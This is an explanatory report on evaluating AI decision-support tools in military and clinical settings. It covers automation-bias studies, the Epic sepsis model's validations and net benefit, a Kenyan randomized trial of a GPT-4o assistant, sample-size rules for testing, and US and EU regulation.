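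CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, groups the limitations of these systems under scope, data, and the way people and machines work together. Scope is a limitation because a system may fail in conditions unlike those in its training data. Physical laws can help predict where a shell will land, but no comparable law predicts what an enemy commander will do. Data are a limitation because wars are rare, sensors cover some places better than others, and an enemy may plant false information. A human reviewer may rely on the same faulty data as the system and so have no independent way to notice the error.

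Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on time pressure in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They argue that decision support systems produce recommendations faster than people can verify them and shape the decision before a person sees it. A commander who receives three ranked options may choose carefully among them without asking what the system left out. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover these systems, because a person still authorises the use of force.

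The memo says these systems are now in operational use, including in Iran, and that Anthropic's model Claude is "reportedly" part of one American system. It does not document a particular strike that went wrong because of AI advice. The technical failures it lists were observed in experiments, and the memo argues that similar failures could plausibly occur in military operations.

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few public experiments. Ten employees of a defence company, none with military experience, protected a simulated site from threats such as intruders by directing a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. An assistant built on OpenAI models suggested the next step and answered questions. Each participant did an easy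 round with 5 threats and a hard round with 14, both with and without the assistant.

| Average result | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, easy round | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, hard round | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved, easy round | 80% | 76% |
| Threats resolved, hard round | 42% | 41% |

The assistant did not measurably increase the number of threats participants resolved or shorten their response times. In the hard round, participants investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats when they had the assistant, a statistically significant difference. Eye tracking suggests this was because the assistant's text drew their attention away from the simulation. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the text and about a quarter less time watching the simulation.

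Most of the assistant's suggestions seemed credible to the research team, which did not formally measure their accuracy. But the assistant described a main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map showed water. When asked for more armed units, it said they were available, although there was only one.

The trial used ten novices and a fairly simple task, so it could easily have missed a benefit that trained officers would get from a better design. Still, a reviewer who reads the advice carefully has less time to watch the situation it describes, and testing the model alone would not have revealed this loss of attention.

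### Ways to design the review

A common proposal is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received an AI opinion either before or after giving their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with ordinary references. In the trial's preprint, average scores were 85% when doctors saw the AI opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first and 75% with ordinary references, so judging first showed no overall advantage. These averages don't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

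Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer seems to make people more independent of the AI, but no better at telling when it is wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Surprisingly, the extra step did not lengthen the task, though this may not hold for work that takes longer than reading an image.

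In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted advice about healthier meals, such as asking them to make their own decision first. These methods reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but participants liked them less. Staff who dislike a safeguard may find ways around it, such as entering the same first answer for every patient.

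Explanations of a model's output have a poor record of helping reviewers catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model, for example one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in older patients, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, but too few clinicians recognized this as a sign that the model might be wrong.

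Showing reviewers evidence may work better than showing them an explanation, because they can judge evidence separately from the model's conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 online workers check factual claims with either search results or a language model's explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. People with explanations worked faster but relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. The main drawback of evidence is therefore that it takes longer to check. In the invented chest-pain example, the tool would show the nurse's original entry on when the pain began instead of a paragraph on why the patient is at low risk.

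Airports have long tested and trained screeners with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could test its reviewers the same way by planting wrong recommendations. Otherwise, it would mostly learn about the mistakes that somebody noticed. If reviewers caught 62 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 52% and 72%.

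Planted errors take up staff time, and the software must remove them before anyone acts on them. They also need to resemble the tool's real mistakes, or staff will learn to spot only the fakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who experienced automation failures during training later checked an automated aid more carefully, though not completely. Their study used a simulated control system, so hospitals would need to test whether the benefit also applies to language-model advice.

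A second reader, like a second model, adds much less protection if it misses the same errors as the first. This can happen when both readers trust the same machine. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions. Training about automation bias reduced that kind of error but did not help people notice problems that the automation had failed to report.

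A second reader costs about as much as the first, so the second should do a different job. In the extradition case, the barrister repeated the false citations in the first document and discovered the problem later by looking for the cases. In a medical decision, one reader could assess the patient without seeing the tool's advice while the other compares that advice with the record.

Limiting how many cases reviewers handle protects the time they need for careful work. American rules, for example, allow people who examine cervical smears under a microscope to screen no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, which would also limit how many targets a unit could process. CSET recommends qualifying examinations for operators in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. Neither CSET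 nor Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite a trial showing how many more errors such measures would catch.

The benefit of a limit depends on which cases people review. Suppose the invented tool makes 200 recommendations a day, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers have 200 minutes. At one minute each, they can read everything, and if they catch 30% of errors they will find 3. At four minutes each, they can check only 50 recommendations but might catch 80% of the errors in them. If the hospital picks the 50 at random, they will contain 2.5 errors on average, and the reviewers will find 2, one fewer than if they had read everything. If the hospital uses a good doubt score to pick the 50, and they include 6 of the 10 errors, the reviewers will find about 5. The other 150 recommendations would still need more reviewers or a safe default, such as admitting the patient.

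## Testing the whole system before and during use

A doubt score, a source check and a human reviewer may each work well alone and still fail together. If reviewers see only the cases that the score marks as doubtful, they miss the errors that the model repeats with confidence. A hospital has to test the whole system, including the staff who use it, to find out how much wrong advice reaches patients. The table lists the usual stages of testing.

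| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal that the stage before cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Developers score the model on past cases that they kept out of training | Overfitting |
| External validation | Researchers test the finished model on cases from another place or time | Dependence on one hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping |
| Silent running | The software stores live recommendations without showing them to anyone | Missing or late data, the number of alerts, and how early they come |
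| Controlled trial | A random half of the staff or patients get the tool | Whether the tool changes decisions and helps patients |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps checking the tool during use | Changes over time, and harms too rare for a trial to detect |

### The Epic sepsis model at another hospital

Sepsis is an organ-damaging reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

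Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight to find one case.

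Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted.

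Epic replied that a higher cut-off, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. But a higher cut-off would have caught even fewer cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all possible cut-offs.

A later study shows how much the timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 among 77,000 patients when the researchers counted predictions from the entire hospital stay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's stricter results, a baseline AUC of 0.62 that fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions made before treatment began. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent predictive ability came from decisions already made by the doctors it was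 meant to warn.

Evaluations at other hospitals found results similar to Michigan's. TechTarget describes a systematic review of external validations in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

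### Net benefit

Accuracy would be a poor measure of this model. At the cut-off of 6, it classified about 80% of the Michigan stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right for 93% of them. AUC avoids that problem, but it doesn't account for how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and it summarizes performance across all cut-offs, when only one is used at a time.

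Net benefit, the measure behind the decision curve analysis that Vickers and colleagues explain, puts both errors on one scale. Let t be the risk threshold for acting, and n the number of patients. Then

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight of a false alarm relative to a caught case. At the invented hospital's 5% threshold, it is 1/19. Net benefit ranks the options in the same order as the "total harm" figures for that hospital.

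Any model has to beat two strategies that need no model: acting on everyone and acting on no one. The table applies the formula to the 2021 counts. Each figure is per 1,000 hospital stays, and one unit equals one caught case of sepsis.

| Threshold for evaluating a patient | Evaluate patients with an alert | Evaluate everyone | Evaluate no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
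| 20% | −17.9 | −167.0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 6, the model is useful only for thresholds between about 5.4% and 12.1%. At a 5% threshold, a hospital would do better to evaluate everyone, and at 20% it would do better to ignore the alerts.

Even that range is generous, because it counts every caught case as a gain. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics. If a hospital counts only those 183, staff must evaluate 38 patients for each one, and the alerts are worth having only at thresholds below 2.6%. Counting only those patients may be too strict, since an alert could help a patient in other ways, but flagging cases that doctors already know about adds little value.

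### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses gradient-boosted trees and which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems while the old version ran silently. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently for nearly 200,000 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

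| Study | Version | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The new version was better at all four sites in the 2026 comparison, where the researchers set each site's cut-off to catch 60% of cases. The score needed to do that was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases than expected, so each hospital needs to choose a cut-off from its own data.

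The 60% figure also excludes the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The new version gives no reliable score in that hour without a count. It therefore caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases (60% of the remaining 70%). A test on tidy historical data could easily miss a gap like this, which depends on how quickly a laboratory returns its results.

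By running the model silently, Dutta and colleagues could also measure the workload before any nurse had to deal with it. At a cut-off that balanced misses against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of all visits. For the cases it caught, the median warning time was 3.4 hours. They found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm.

The overall AUC of 0.89 was partly due to easy cases. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions. A buyer who asks a vendor for an AUC should also ask which patients and which definition it is based on.

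### A trial of a language-model assistant

Running a tool silently cannot show what staff would do with its advice. Comparing a hospital before and after it installs a tool can also be misleading. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But staff watching for sepsis may diagnose more of the mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment doesn't improve. Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups work during the same period.

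*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest randomised trials of a language model in ordinary care. The trial took place between April and July 2025 in 16 Kenyan clinics run by a private company, Penda Health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read each officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

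The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

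Neither difference was statistically significant. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

The tool did improve the officers' notes. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. This fits an earlier study in the same clinics, which found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a better note does not prove that the patient received better care. For example, officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs no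 more accurately with the tool than without it.

The trial also showed that officers often set aside good advice, the opposite of automation bias. Testing the model alone would have missed this problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Officers fully followed only 20% of the warnings and partly followed another 57%. The experts considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

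Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. Her story is compatible with the trial's result, because a tool can help a few patients greatly without measurably changing the average. It can also harm a few without anyone noticing. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but they say the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. They also say that detecting modest changes in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

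The result may not apply to the invented chest-pain tool, because the trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care and only 1.5% of the patients analysed were over 55. OpenAI gave Penda Health computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n cases without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

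3/n.

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one of the 3,000 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested, or 1.6 in 1,000. The tester would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second failure, to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The invented tool makes 200 recommendations a day, so 3,000 cases take 15 days of silent running. Even if it makes no errors in those cases, it could still make almost one error every five days in use, or about 70 a year.

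The rule holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n, and the test needs 5,000 cases. Cases also may not be independent, because failures tend to cluster among one doctor's patients or among notes from the same template. To allow for this, the Kenyan trial enrolled 1.5 times as many patients as independent cases would have required. With the same allowance, finding no tool-related serious harm among 4,693 patients only suggests a rate below about 1 in 1,000.

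Which cases to count depends on the failure being measured. To show that the hypothetical tool misses fewer than 1 in 100 heart attacks, the hospital needs to test it on 300 patients who had heart attacks, and the tool must flag all of them. If 8% of patients have heart attacks, the hospital must test about 3,750 patients to find those 300. Testing 3,000 healthy 25-year-olds would show almost nothing about missed heart attacks, because very few of them would have one.

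### Updates and monitoring

An update restarts the count because the 3,000 clean cases came from the old model. Even a new random seed can change which patients a model gets wrong, and a new language model usually differs from its predecessor far more than that. Agweyu and colleagues also limit their result to the version of GPT-4o they tested. A new prompt or a new set of retrieval documents can also change the advice.

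The hospital doesn't have to repeat all the work when it restarts. If it kept the complete inputs of its 3,000 cases, it can run the new version on them. Earlier verdicts still apply where the recommendation is the same, so experts need to check only the recommendations that changed. The hospital should also add recent cases, because developers who keep adjusting a model to pass the same 3,000 will eventually fit it to them. The hospital can do this only if it knows when the model changes, so its contract with the vendor should require notice of every update.

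An unchanged model can also become less reliable as conditions change. Patients' outcomes may not be known for weeks, but a hospital can monitor the tool's inputs and outputs daily and investigate sudden changes. For example, if the share of patients it advises sending home jumps from 60% to 75% in a week, a laboratory may have started reporting a blood test in different units.

Once staff act on a tool's advice, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Wong and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that a sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of their definition of sepsis, so the response to the alert can make it look correct. The opposite can happen with the chest-pain tool. If it warns of a heart attack and prompt treatment prevents one, the warning looks like a false alarm.

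Wong and colleagues checked for the first problem by comparing the sepsis rate with the rate in earlier years, and found no significant change. A hospital can also have experts who haven't seen the tool's output review a random sample of cases. The sample should include patients sent home on the tool's recommendation.

### What the rules require

American bank regulators describe a similar process for financial models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness (whether the design and assumptions make sense), outcomes analysis (how the outputs compare with what happened) and ongoing monitoring. It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get a model changed. It states that a model's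 inherent risk increases with its complexity, and that banks should validate models they buy as well as those they build.

The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", although it expects banks to decide on suitable controls for them. In April, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, another of the regulators, said the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of such systems. SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so a bank that copied Robodebt's division by 26 could argue that it had no model to validate. The guidance is not enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

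The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, or how urgently emergency patients need care. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life, but the Act sets no minimum figure. Providers must test a system against measures chosen in advance, state its accuracy figures in the instructions, and monitor it after sale. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

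These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Under the original Act, those products include medical devices.

In the United States, the main question for clinical software is whether it counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software escapes that label if it meets four conditions:

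- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The agency still doubts that professionals can review the basis of advice in an emergency, so the invented chest-pain tool would probably count as a device. The FDA can approve a plan for future updates to a device, so the company doesn't have to submit a new application for each change that follows the plan.

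Software that meets all four conditions needs no FDA review, so the hospital that buys it may be the first to test it independently. Kenya's regulator similarly decided that AI Consult was outside its authority. The fourth American condition also depends on doctors taking the opportunity to review the advice, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many will not.
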